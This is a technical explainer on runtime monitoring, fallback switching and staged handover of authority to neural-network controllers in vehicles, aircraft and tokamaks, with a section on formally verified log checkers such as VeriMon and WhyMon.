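Let α be the chance that the monitor allows the vehicle to drive on when the door is closed, and β the chance that it refuses when the door is open. Let δ measure how much the sensor data differ between the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that every monitor satisfies

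α + β + δ ≥ 1

With the door closed, the monitor allows the vehicle to drive on with probability at most α. Opening the door changes the probability of any result by at most δ, so the probability of permission with the door open is at most α + δ. This probability is also equal to 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If δ is 0.2 and the team accepts α = 0.001, then β is at least 0.799, so the vehicle would stop at an open door about four times out of five. To reduce unnecessary stops to 1% with the same α, the team would need sensor data with δ of at least 0.989. Improving the monitor's software would not change this limit, because the proof does not depend on how the monitor decides.

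Engineers can still keep the vehicle safe by banning glass doors from the operating envelope or adding an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass. The monitor can also delay its decision. If the vehicle is 20 metres from the door, every command is still recoverable whether the door is open or closed. At 10 m/s, it has about 0.85 seconds before it reaches the switching distance, where the door's state starts to matter. Further readings in that time help only if they differ between an open and a closed door. Otherwise, the vehicle has to brake.

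*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* shows that corrupted measurements raise the same problem, because an attacker who controls enough sensors can make a safe state and an unsafe state look identical.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

Some machines rely on a neural network as their barrier certificate, the function that must not fall below zero. Proving that such a certificate is valid over the whole state space can take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) avoid most of that work by checking the certificate only in states the machine could reach soon.

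In each cycle, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a chosen time. This requires a model of the machine and limits on the commands, but no access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does no further checks in that cycle. Otherwise, it finds the boundary where the certificate equals zero and checks the certificate's conditions there. Because the certificate is a ReLU network, the monitor can check each small piece of the state space with only a few linear inequalities. It works outwards from one piece to its neighbours, and if any piece fails the check, the fallback takes over.

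The machine keeps moving while a check runs, and the result must remain valid until the next one arrives. Each check must therefore finish within one cycle and cover the time the fallback needs plus two cycles. The vehicle takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so with 50-millisecond cycles, each check would have to cover the next 2.1 seconds.

One test of the monitor used a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control cycle of 100 milliseconds. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It also found a fault in a larger certificate, a network with 16 layers, but reached no answer after two hours on another with 8 layers. The runtime monitor found faults in both larger certificates.

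The number of faults the monitor found depended on how far ahead it checked. For the 16-layer certificate, it flagged 5 of 323 simulated flights when checking four seconds ahead and 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead. A flag means that the certificate is wrong somewhere the satellite could reach in that time, not that the satellite would have become unsafe. For the other flights, the faulty certificate was good enough in the region the monitor checked.

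Checks took less than 16 milliseconds per cycle on average, which is promising, but the guarantee depends on the slowest check. Checks take longer near the certificate's boundary because there are more pieces to examine, and the fallback also has the least time to act there. Until engineers can bound the slowest check, the method is probably more useful for finding faulty certificates during testing than for protecting a machine on its own.

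### When the machine changes

The theorem by Wan and colleagues lets developers replace the network without changing the safety argument, but a change to the machine can invalidate that argument. If a heavier load cuts the vehicle's braking and acceleration by a fifth, the switching distance at 10 m/s rises from 11.49 to 13.98 metres. A monitor that still uses the old figure will act too late, even if its code has been verified.

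*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulation. The researchers trained networks by trial and error to steer a wheeled robot to a goal past ten round obstacles. A shield, a safety filter like those described earlier, corrected any command that would leave the robot too little room to brake. The researchers then varied the robot's braking force, driving force and mass, and ran each of five networks 100 times at every setting.

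The robot collided mainly when its brakes were weaker or its mass was greater than the original shield assumed. Updating these assumed values eliminated the collisions at every setting. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak, but it gave the network more freedom when they were stronger, and the robot then reached its goal more often.

Retraining the networks after the update mattered much less. It helped when the driving force was high but made little difference in most other cases. The researchers attribute this partly to the robot's simplicity and expect larger effects for more complex machines. The number of interventions was also a poor indicator of performance, since some changes led to more interventions but equally good or better results.

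Their broader proposal is to link the shield to the other engineering models of the machine. When someone changes the mass or the brakes in one model, the software checks the shield's assumptions against the change and updates any that no longer match. In the simulation, the shield could take the exact new values from the simulated robot. A real vehicle has no source of exact values, and nobody enters a new value as the brake pads gradually wear.

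A model monitor can help detect changes that nobody recorded. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising. The team can also run the same comparison later on logs. It could keep the vehicle's weight and guaranteed braking in one file that both the switch and the simulator read, and measure the braking at the start of each shift. If the measured value is below the one in the file, the vehicle should not drive until someone has corrected the file and recalculated the switching distance.

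## Transferring authority in stages

A correct switching distance keeps the vehicle from hitting the obstacle when the network makes a mistake, but it is no evidence that the network drives well. A team can test that by giving the network authority in steps, each with written conditions for going further and for going back.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | Move on when | Move back when |
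|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Wrong or invalid outputs on real inputs | Where the network's own commands would lead | The team can explain every dangerous request | A new recording produces a dangerous request |
| Simulation | Whole approaches under the network's control, including collisions | Anything the simulator gets wrong | The vehicle stops in time in every required scenario, with and without injected faults | Measurements from the vehicle contradict the simulator |
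| Shadow operation | Timing and outputs on the real vehicle | The effect of the network's commands | The network meets its deadlines and its disagreements with the old software are harmless | A new kind of disagreement appears |
| Advice to an operator | Which suggestions experienced people reject | Performance without a person filtering the commands | Operators rarely need to reject a suggestion, and they catch planted errors | Operators accept planted errors |
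| Limited authority | Real driving inside the limits | Driving outside them | Interventions stay below the written rate and the fallback works every time | The vehicle breaks a limit or the switch acts late |
| Full authority within the envelope | Long-term performance and rarer faults | New conditions and later changes | A wider envelope needs a new approval | Performance falls, or the vehicle or its surroundings change |

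How many runs each stage needs depends on the failure rate that the team has to demonstrate.

The advice stage suits slow decisions. A person can't approve 20 acceleration commands a second, so the vehicle's network would suggest a cruising speed or a stopping point instead. The Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots stays at this stage permanently.

Rolling back a stage returns the control function to the old software, or to an earlier version of the network, until the team has found the cause of a problem. The fallback controller, by contrast, brakes within a cycle and may return authority seconds later. After a rollback, the network should restart at the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If it brakes late because of an unusual load, for example, the team should add that load to the simulator before trying the road again.

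The switch and the fallback stay in place even when the learned component has full authority. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, finds that the public evidence for their safety consists mainly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical systems will need runtime limits. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that does remove the old controller completely. It chooses between the old controller and the network at every step, gradually favouring the network until it acts alone. The paper derives a lower bound on the chance that the network then reaches its goal, but the method does not guarantee safety, so the vehicle would still need its fallback.

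### What replay and shadow operation leave out

Replay tests for driving typically measure how closely a model imitates recorded expert driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that in real driving, every scene follows from the driver's earlier actions, including errors. A recording contains only the scenes that the recorded driver's actions led to. Shadow operation has the same weakness, even though its inputs are live, because the old software is still driving.

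Suppose the old software starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle, at a gentle 2.5 m/s². In the log, the vehicle is then always travelling at about 7.7 m/s when it is 12 metres away. A network that brakes later could reach the same point at 10 m/s, but the log contains no examples of the vehicle travelling that fast at that distance.

Shadow operation can also make late braking look like a brief mismatch between the network's output and the old software's. If the network would start braking half a second late, the outputs differ for ten cycles. By then the old software is already slowing the vehicle, the network requests braking too, and the outputs match again. With the network in control, the vehicle would have travelled another five metres before it began to brake.

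Some errors grow once the network controls the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle hits a bump every ten seconds, or 200 cycles, which knocks it 12 centimetres off the centre of its lane. The old software removes a tenth of the offset in each cycle, so the offset falls to 10.8 and then 9.7 centimetres, and soon disappears. The network steers identically at offsets up to 10 centimetres. Beyond that, where it had little training data, its steering increases the offset by 2% per cycle. In shadow operation the old software steers, so the two controllers disagree only when the offset is 12 or 10.8 centimetres. These are two cycles in every 200, so the controllers agree at 99% of the recorded states.

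When the network takes control, the first bump sends the vehicle off course. The offset grows from 12 to 12.2 and then 12.5 centimetres, and never returns below 10, where the network steers correctly. After 108 cycles, or 5.4 seconds, the vehicle is more than a metre from the centre of its lane. The log has no offset above 12 centimetres, so the only warning was the 1% of disagreements. The team should therefore look at where the controllers disagree instead of relying on an overall score.

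A test in which the network drives can reveal this kind of drift. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a network drove for hours in the CARLA simulator without collisions or human help. It ran at the same rate as the vehicle's network, and every input depended on its own earlier decisions. This was an informal observation on roads without other traffic, but a network with the steering fault above would have failed within ten minutes.

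The vehicle's team can also collect some of the missing states before the network drives on a real route. It can start simulations from logged states and let the network continue from there. In an empty yard, it can make the old software steer 20 or 30 centimetres off centre and compare how the two controllers respond. It can then give the network control for one second after a bump. The faulty network would increase the offset to about 18 centimetres before the old software took over, enough to reveal the problem while keeping the vehicle in its lane.

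### Ways to limit authority

Lowering the top speed gives the vehicle the most protection. Reducing it from 36 km/h (10 m/s) to 15 km/h (4.2 m/s) shortens the switching distance from 11.49 to 2.36 metres and cuts the energy of a collision at top speed to about a sixth. However, good driving at 15 km/h is weak evidence that the network will drive well at 36 km/h, where it has to recognise obstacles from much farther away.

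Limiting the size of the network's commands helps only a little. Halving its maximum acceleration to 1 m/s² shortens the switching distance by only 22 centimetres, because most of that distance is needed to stop from the current speed. Engineers can also limit how fast a command changes. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), the network can only raise or lower each actuator's setting by a small step, and the setting must stay within a fixed range. In the vehicle, such a limit should apply only to increases in acceleration, as it does when authority returns to the network, without restricting braking.

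A team can also restrict the conditions in which the network may act. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets such limits for a planned flight test in which a neural network controls a wingman aircraft. The test takes place inside a designated range, between a minimum and maximum altitude, in clear weather and with only two aircraft. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the range.

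The region can depend on the machine's state as well as its location. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) shrink the set of safe states by a fixed factor and let a network learn only inside the smaller set. When the system reaches the boundary of that set, a controller based on a physical model takes over until the system is back inside. But if the vehicle's network had authority only when obstacles were more than 20 metres away, the team would learn nothing about how it brakes near them. A team can start with a region that excludes all the difficult states, but the network's performance there is a poor basis for giving it full authority.

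Giving the learned component control for short periods exposes errors that grow quickly, such as the steering fault, but not errors that grow slowly. The sensor drift described earlier would change the distance estimate by only 3 centimetres in a three-second test. Lengthening the period of control is therefore a separate step, even when the speed and the route stay the same.

Limiting the number of units that use a learned component reduces the total damage from a fault. If one vehicle in a fleet of 20 uses the network, a fault affects one vehicle instead of 20, although people near that vehicle are no safer. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this inside a single machine. A network estimates the probability of an instability in the plasma. Above 10%, one microwave source switches to suppressing it, and above 20%,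 a second source joins. A false alarm at 12% therefore diverts only one source.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 flights to test learned agents between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the aircraft and switch between agents, but they never had to take over.

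The agents trained in simulation before they flew. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose engagements with a human-flown F-16. The team reached that stage less than a year after the first agents were installed.

The aircraft also had an older protection system, its safety trips. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the trips monitor more than 200 limits, date from the late 1990s and stayed the same when the learned agents were added. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips let its team update an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without raising new airworthiness or safety issues. The team could do this because the safety argument did not depend on the network.

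DVIDS, the US military's media service, adds that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so no single version flew on all of them.

Early flights also revealed a problem the simulator had missed. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one of the developers recalls that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule that tied closing speed to the distance from the other aircraft. Engineers in effect moved the agent back a stage to add the rule to its training, then returned it to flight, and the company reports immediate improvements in later flights.

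Another X-62A campaign tested the protection with a human at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft approaches a limit. In September 2024 the filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The vehicle's team could likewise test the switch before the network gets any authority, by having a driver accelerate towards a soft obstacle. If the switch fails, the driver can still brake.

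In later flights, the agents had new tasks and sensors. During the HAVE HEAT campaign, an agent carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights using targeting data from a live infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

In July 2026 the programme expanded beyond its one special aircraft. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced that a learned agent was flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet. The pilot can change between human and AI control with one switch. Returning to human control is simple because the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The announcement gives no figures on how well the agent flew, and pilots still monitor it from the cockpit.

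In all these flights, the fallback included trained pilots who were expecting trouble. A warehouse vehicle whose supervisor oversees ten machines would need stronger automatic protection.

### A van limited to 15 km/h

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) took a driving network from simulation to a full-size electric Ford van without any training on real roads. The network could output speeds of up to 35 km/h, but a separate safety layer capped the speed at 15 km/h and limited how fast the steering could change. The layer applied full braking if an output was invalid, an obstacle came too close, or the van strayed from its lane or the permitted area. A safety driver could take over at any time.

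Before the road trials, the researchers replayed recorded camera images through the network. Its requested speed fell by 0.7 km/h on average when an obstacle was in view, and by 2.4 km/h, to 30 km/h, for a pedestrian near a stop sign. These drops are small, but the researchers treat the test only as a check that the network reacts to hazards, not as a measure of how much the van would slow down, because single images cannot reproduce how each command changes the next image.

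On the road, the network completed 18 of 20 trials following another car, 16 of 20 around a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. An alternative network with the same interfaces and safety layer completed 14, 5 and 2. The gap was widest at the stop sign, where the safety driver had to intervene in 4 trials with the first network and 16 with the alternative.

The better network had completed only 8 of 30 routes in simulation with the same interfaces, and at most 10% in simulated towns it had not trained in. The simulated routes were much harder, with dense traffic and traffic lights, so the researchers could reasonably try simple tasks at low speed with a driver ready to brake. They call the trials, which used one van at one site on one day, a proof of concept. In a handover, one intervention in every five stop-sign trials would be a reason to keep the limits and return to training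 rather than raise the speed.

Simulation may be better at ranking two networks than at predicting whether either is ready. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested a driving network before and after an update that had raised its simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. The updated version also did better on a real vehicle, getting farther before the safety driver intervened in all six pairs of drives and averaging 51.6 metres instead of 41.2. But neither version completed the 144-metre route, because the safety driver had to stop every drive in the first half of the same curve.

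### Plasma control for seconds at a time

A tokamak produces plasma in separate pulses, or shots, so it is easy to limit a controller's authority by time. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) let their network take over control of the plasma's shape near the end of shots, when a failure would not disturb other researchers' experiments.

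In the first test, a separate fast controller continued to stabilise the plasma's vertical position. In the next shot, the network was in control for 3 seconds instead of 0.5, although its training episodes had lasted at most one second. The researchers also switched off the fast controller during that shot, and the quality of control did not change.

In the longer test, the network kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the network's reference case, and the network produced 15% less total coil current. This network would have met a condition based only on the centre's position. The researchers changed how they simulated plasma pressure in training, and the next networks generally kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target.

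Rothstein and colleagues describe a common framework for such experiments at DIII-D. The framework checks inputs for errors and old time stamps, and keeps every command between a minimum and a maximum. If an essential input fails, or two controllers send conflicting commands, it sends no command. They warn that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest a controlled shutdown of the plasma as a future default. The equivalent default for the vehicle has to be braking.

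An experiment on EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the company ENN in China, shows why a time limit also needs an exit condition based on the machine's state. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a network control of the plasma's vertical position during a fixed part of each shot, with the normal controller acting before and after. The network kept the plasma stable while in control in more than ten shots. For seven of them, the researchers compared the network's first 100 milliseconds with the 100 milliseconds before it took over. Both controllers typically had average errors of 1 to 5 millimetres, and the network used less coil voltage in all seven shots.

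In one shot, the network had authority for 200 milliseconds. Halfway through, the plasma current began to fall and the plasma drifted and oscillated more and more, but the network stayed in control for the full period. A rule that returned authority to the normal controller as soon as the current started to fall would have done so about 100 milliseconds earlier. Such a rule needs its own test, because the normal controller would have to take over while the plasma was changing.

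### When the way back no longer works

A successful handover can make the fallback less reliable through disuse. If the vehicle's network always brakes gently, the fallback may not act for months. The brake measurement at the start of each shift should therefore use the real monitor and switch, so that it tests them too. The team should also trigger the fallback from difficult, high-speed states that the network can reach, because the old software may never have entered them.

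Operators can lose the habit of checking. Suppose the network makes 2,000 suggestions a week and one is dangerous. An operator who approves everything without looking makes the right choice 99.95% of the time, so a high rate of correct approvals doesn't show that the operator is paying attention. Planting errors among the suggestions is a better test, provided the software discards any that the operator approves. A supervisor is also too slow to replace the switch. If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press a stop button, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 15 metres in that time, which is more than the switching distance.

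Rolling back to unchanged software can still fail if the vehicle has changed. Suppose a mechanic moves the range sensor back by 30 centimetres and the team corrects the distance only in the network's settings. After a rollback, the old software overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 30 centimetres. If it brakes at what it calculates to be the last safe point, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 1.7 m/s.

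The team should therefore store the old software together with its settings and update both whenever the vehicle changes. Running the old software in shadow while the network drives will reveal missing inputs and wrong distances. However, this tests the old software only in states that the network's driving produces, just as earlier shadow operation tested the network only in states that the old software produced. The old software also needs to drive regularly, first at 15 km/h and then at full speed.

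A rollback drill should begin with a realistic fault. One predictor in the DIII-D framework has a setting that lets operators replace the network's output with values they choose, to test how the rest of the system responds. With a similar setting, the vehicle's team could simulate a failing network, order a rollback and time each step until the old software is driving. The drill should include a network that has stopped responding, because a rollback that waits for the network to shut down properly would fail in that case.

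## What checking the logs can prove

At every stage of a handover, someone has to check the logs to see whether the vehicle kept to its written conditions. The vehicle runs 72,000 cycles an hour, so a program has to read the logs. Unlike the runtime monitor, this program reads the records afterwards and cannot brake the vehicle. A proof can rule out errors in the program, but not in the rule it checks or the records it reads.

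### From a rule to a formula

The vehicle must apply its brakes within 50 ms after every alarm. A program can check this rule only if both events are defined exactly. An alarm occurs when the monitor detects that the vehicle is at or inside the switching distance, and its time is recorded as the moment the measurements reach the monitor. The brakes count as applied when they reach full force.

Engineers write such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. In MTL, with times in milliseconds, the rule is

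□ (*alarm* → ◇[0, 50] *brake*)

The arrow means "if … then", □ means "at every point from here on", and ◇[0, 50] means "at some point between 0 and 50 ms from here".

A trace is a sequence of records, each with a timestamp and the events that happened at that time. The program evaluates the formula from the inside out. ◇[0, 50] *brake* is true at a record if that record, or a later one timestamped at most 50 ms after it, contains *brake*. The part in brackets is true at a record if the record contains no alarm or if ◇[0, 50] *brake* is true there. The whole formula is true if that part is true at every record.

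If 20 vehicles share a log, this version has a flaw, because braking by one vehicle would count as the response to an alarm in another. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves this by attaching data to events:

□ ∀*v* (*alarm*(*v*) → ◇[0, 50] *brake*(*v*))

The symbol ∀*v* means "for every vehicle *v*", so the alarm and the braking must now come from the same vehicle.

### Checking a short log

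The following log from one vehicle contains three alarms.

| Time | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.000 s | Alarm 1 | Braking is due by 2.050 s |
| 2.042 s | Brakes at full force | Satisfied after 42 ms |
| 5.100 s | Alarm 2 | Braking is due by 5.150 s |
| 5.163 s | Brakes at full force | Violated, 13 ms late |
| 7.400 s | Alarm 3 | Braking is due by 7.450 s |
| 7.430 s | End of log | Undecided |

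The program keeps a list of alarms that have had no response yet. It removes alarm 1 from the list when it reads the braking record at 2.042 s. For alarm 2, it can report a violation at the first record later than 5.150 s, whatever that record contains. A record at exactly 5.150 s would not be enough, because the next record might have the same timestamp and contain the braking.

The log ends 30 ms after alarm 3. The vehicle may have braked at 7.445 s or not at all, and the log contains no evidence that makes either more likely.

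*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines the three verdicts by the possible continuations of a trace. The verdict is satisfied if the rule holds in all of them, violated if it holds in none, and undecided otherwise. Some other logics treat the end of the trace as the end of the run, so alarm 3 would count as violated under them. Amjad and colleagues consider this unsuitable for monitoring, because a log is normally only the beginning of a longer run. An assessor should find out which convention a tool follows before using it.

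An undecided alarm at the end of a log may be a sign of a crash. If the vehicle hits an obstacle and its computer loses power, the last record may well be an alarm with no response. A team that discards undecided alarms could therefore discard the only crash in its data. It should look for other evidence about each one, such as data from a separate recorder or the position in which the vehicle came to rest.

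### When the timestamps are slightly wrong

Suppose each timestamp can be off by 5 ms in either direction. Braking may then have come anywhere from 32 to 52 ms after alarm 1, so this alarm is undecided too. The requirement is still violated for alarm 2, because the delay was at least 53 ms.

The definition of the verdicts needs a small extension to cover this case. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, bases the verdict on what an observer can know, and considers every run that fits the observations. These runs may differ after the log ends, as with alarm 3. If the clocks are inexact, they may also differ during the recording.

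*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, gives a related rule. The order of two events is certain only if their timestamps differ by more than the sum of their possible errors, which is 10 ms here. The timestamps for Alarm 1 and its braking are 42 ms apart, so their order is certain even though the exact delay is not.

An ordinary checker can handle such errors if the team runs it twice, once with a limit of 40 ms and once with a limit of 60 ms. Alarms that meet the 40 ms limit according to the recorded times certainly met the real limit of 50 ms, and those that miss the 60 ms limit certainly missed the real one. Alarms in between remain undecided, and for this vehicle that would be nearly all of them, because the brakes alone may take 40 ms to build up force.

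The better solution is more accurate timing. If each timestamp is accurate to within 1 ms, the delay after alarm 1 was between 40 and 44 ms, and the verdict is "satisfied". Using the same clock to stamp both events also helps. If that clock is always 5 ms fast, the error cancels when the program subtracts one time from the other, but the errors of separate clocks in the monitor and the brakes may not cancel.

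### What a finite log can confirm or refute

The verdict on a single alarm may not settle the verdict on the whole rule. Alarm 2 violates the rule, and no later record can change that. But if the log contained only alarm 1, the whole rule would be undecided, because the vehicle might respond too late to the next alarm.

Logs can refute a safety property, which is a property whose every violation shows up in some finite trace, but they cannot prove it. For example, a log that contains a collision refutes "the vehicle never hits an obstacle", but a log without one cannot prove it, however long the log is, because the vehicle could still hit an obstacle after the last record.

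A single recovery in the log confirms that "the vehicle eventually recovers", if recovery means that the network regains authority after the fallback has acted. A log without a recovery can't refute the statement, because the vehicle might still recover after the log ends.

| Requirement | Can a log confirm it? | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never hits an obstacle | No | Yes |
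| The vehicle eventually recovers | Yes | No |
| The vehicle eventually recovers after every alarm | No | No |
| The vehicle brakes within 50 ms of every alarm | No | Yes |
| The vehicle brakes within 50 ms of every alarm in an eight-hour shift | Yes | Yes |

A requirement is monitorable if a program that reads finite traces can give useful verdicts on it, but researchers define "useful" differently. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) requires a program that detects every violation or one that detects every satisfaction. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) uses a weaker definition, under which every finite trace must have at least one possible continuation that determines whether the requirement is met.

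The rule "the vehicle eventually docks or never raises an alarm" illustrates the difference. It meets the weaker definition because any trace could continue with the vehicle docking, which would prove that the rule holds. But if the vehicle raises an alarm and then never docks, it breaks the rule, and the violation can't be detected from any finite trace. The stronger definition is more useful for a safety assessment, and the assessor needs the version of it that guarantees every violation will be detected.

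Amara and colleagues also give a simple test for MTL formulas. MTL builds its other operators from "until", so "eventually *p*" is short for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" for "not (true until not *p*)". The test is to count how many negations surround each "until" that has no time limit. A program can detect every violation of the formula if the number is always odd, and every satisfaction if it is always even.

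"Always safe" has one such "until" inside one negation, so it can be refuted by a log but the test gives no way to confirm it. "Eventually recovers" has one inside no negation, so a log can confirm it. "Eventually recovers after every alarm" expands to

not (true until (*alarm* and not (true until *recovered*)))

The outer "until" is inside one negation and the inner one is inside two, so the formula fails both versions of the test. Adding a deadline for recovery, such as five seconds, removes the inner "until" from the count, and a log can then refute the rule. If the outer "until" is also limited to an eight-hour shift, neither counts, and a log that runs slightly past the last braking deadline can prove or refute the rule.

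Requirements without deadlines are common. Fischer cites earlier research on 97 formulas based on common specification patterns, which found that for 43 of them a monitor would return "inconclusive" on every possible trace. Fischer's method instead gives a prediction and a level of confidence, but it assumes that the system moves at random between a finite number of states and that every possible move has at least a known minimum probability. Those assumptions would be hard to defend for a vehicle with continuously varying speeds and a neural network. Writing a deadline into the requirement is easier, and the team needs one anyway to design the fallback.

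### VeriMon and its proof

A log checker can also have bugs. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, presents VeriMon, a checker whose algorithm they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL accepts a proof only if a small, well-understood core of the program can check every step.

The theorem establishes that VeriMon is sound, meaning that whatever it reports is true in every possible continuation of the log. It also establishes that VeriMon is eventually complete, meaning that if the log already settles a result, VeriMon will report it after reading enough further records. Like the stopping-distance proof, this proof relies on an invariant, which here links the program's memory to the meaning of the formula.

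VeriMon accepts only formulas with finite future time limits, so it would reject "eventually recovers" without a deadline. For the braking rule, the engineers leave out the □ ("always") operator, and VeriMon evaluates the rest at every record. To find violations, they give it the negated rule, "there is an alarm and no braking within 50 ms".

Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with two events, *d* and *e*, that both happen at time 1 and each need a matching response one or two time units later. The response to *d* comes at time 2 and the response to *e* at time 5. VeriMon reports only *e*, and only after reading the record at time 5, because until then a response to *e* at time 2 or 3 could still have arrived.

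When VeriMon searches for violations, it prints nothing for satisfied or undecided alarms. On the short log above, it would report alarm 2 and leave out alarms 1 and 3. The team can tell satisfied alarms from undecided ones with a second run that searches for "there is an alarm and braking within 50 ms". Any alarm that appears in neither run's output is undecided.

VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second on a formula with both past and future operators, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly, the established but unverified tool it is based on. If the vehicle writes four records per cycle, an eight-hour shift produces 2.3 million records, which VeriMon would check in about ten minutes at its measured speed. That is fast enough to check logs between shifts, although the speed depends on the formula.

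Schneider and colleagues generated about 2,800 lines of VeriMon's code from their verified definitions. The proof does not cover the rest, which is MonPoly's existing parsers for the formula and the log, and about 130 lines that connect the parts. If a parser skipped every line it could not read, the verified code would still work correctly, but it would be checking an incomplete log.

Schneider and colleagues also used VeriMon, the verified checker, to test two unverified ones. They ran all three on thousands of random formulas and logs, compared the results, and found two errors in MonPoly. One made it report a violation at a position after the end of the log. The other, in a heavily optimised part of the code, gave wrong results for one type of formula. A team that needs MonPoly's speed could use it every day and compare its results with VeriMon's on a sample of logs.

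*A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* presents VeriMon+, a later and faster verified monitor that covers everything MonPoly can express, including sums. Schneider and Traytel (2026) provide the original machine-checked proof in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, in a version dated February 2026, so an assessor can rerun the proof instead of trusting it.

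### WhyMon and its certificates

Developers can have the checker output a proof of each verdict instead of proving the checker itself correct. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, presents WhyMon, a checker that does this with proof trees. Each tree breaks a verdict down into facts that another program can look up in the log.

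For alarm 1, the proof would include the alarm at 2.000 s, the braking at 2.042 s, and the claim that the 42 ms between them is within the limit. For alarm 2, it would list every record from 5.100 to 5.150 s and include the claim that none contains braking. The second program, the proof checker, confirms each claim and checks that the list omits no record from that period.

WhyMon itself has about 4,500 lines of unverified code. The proof checker has about 1,700 lines, generated from 6,400 lines of Isabelle definitions and proofs. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) presents that verification. If a bug in WhyMon produces a wrong verdict, no valid proof of that verdict exists, so the checker rejects whatever WhyMon supplies as proof.

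A bug could still make WhyMon skip an alarm, and then there would be no proof to reject. The assessor should use a separate program to count the alarms in the log and check that each has a certified verdict. The proof checker also works on the log after other software has read it, so a reading error could give both WhyMon and the checker wrong data.

WhyMon handles some formulas that VeriMon must reject. For example, "which vehicles raised no alarm?" has infinitely many answers if any number could identify a vehicle. WhyMon groups together all the values that appear in neither the log nor the formula, because one proof works for all of them.

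One log in the WhyMon case study has about 5 million time-points, which the vehicle would take 69 hours to record at one per cycle. *WHYMON* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel) also describes a graphical interface for exploring the proofs. The interface is especially useful when people disagree about a verdict, since they can trace it to individual records.

### What the proofs leave out

Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four questions about a system that draws conclusions from records: whether the rule has an exact meaning, whether the algorithm evaluates it correctly, whether someone can check a single result independently, and whether the result describes what happened. They give VeriMon as an example for the second question and WhyMon for the third. Neither tool can be used to answer the fourth, because both take the log as given.

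| Gap | How a bad run can look clean | What reduces the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Events never logged | The log loses an alarm, so the program never looks for the braking | Numbered records, with an entry for every cycle |
| Wrong clocks | An alarm gets its timestamp 20 ms late, so a delay of 62 ms looks like 42 ms | One clock for both events, and timestamps from the moment of the event |
| Altered records | Someone changes 5.163 s to 5.143 s | Tamper-evident records, with copies on another machine |
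| Sensors that misreport the world | The range sensor reads five metres too far, and the monitor raises no alarm | A second type of sensor, and test approaches with a tape-measured distance |
| A formula that misses the hazard | The vehicle meets the 50 ms limit but brakes too late to stop | Limits derived from the time budget, and trials on logs of known failures |
| Future runs | A fault first appears after the log ends | More runs in more varied conditions, with the switch and fallback still in place |

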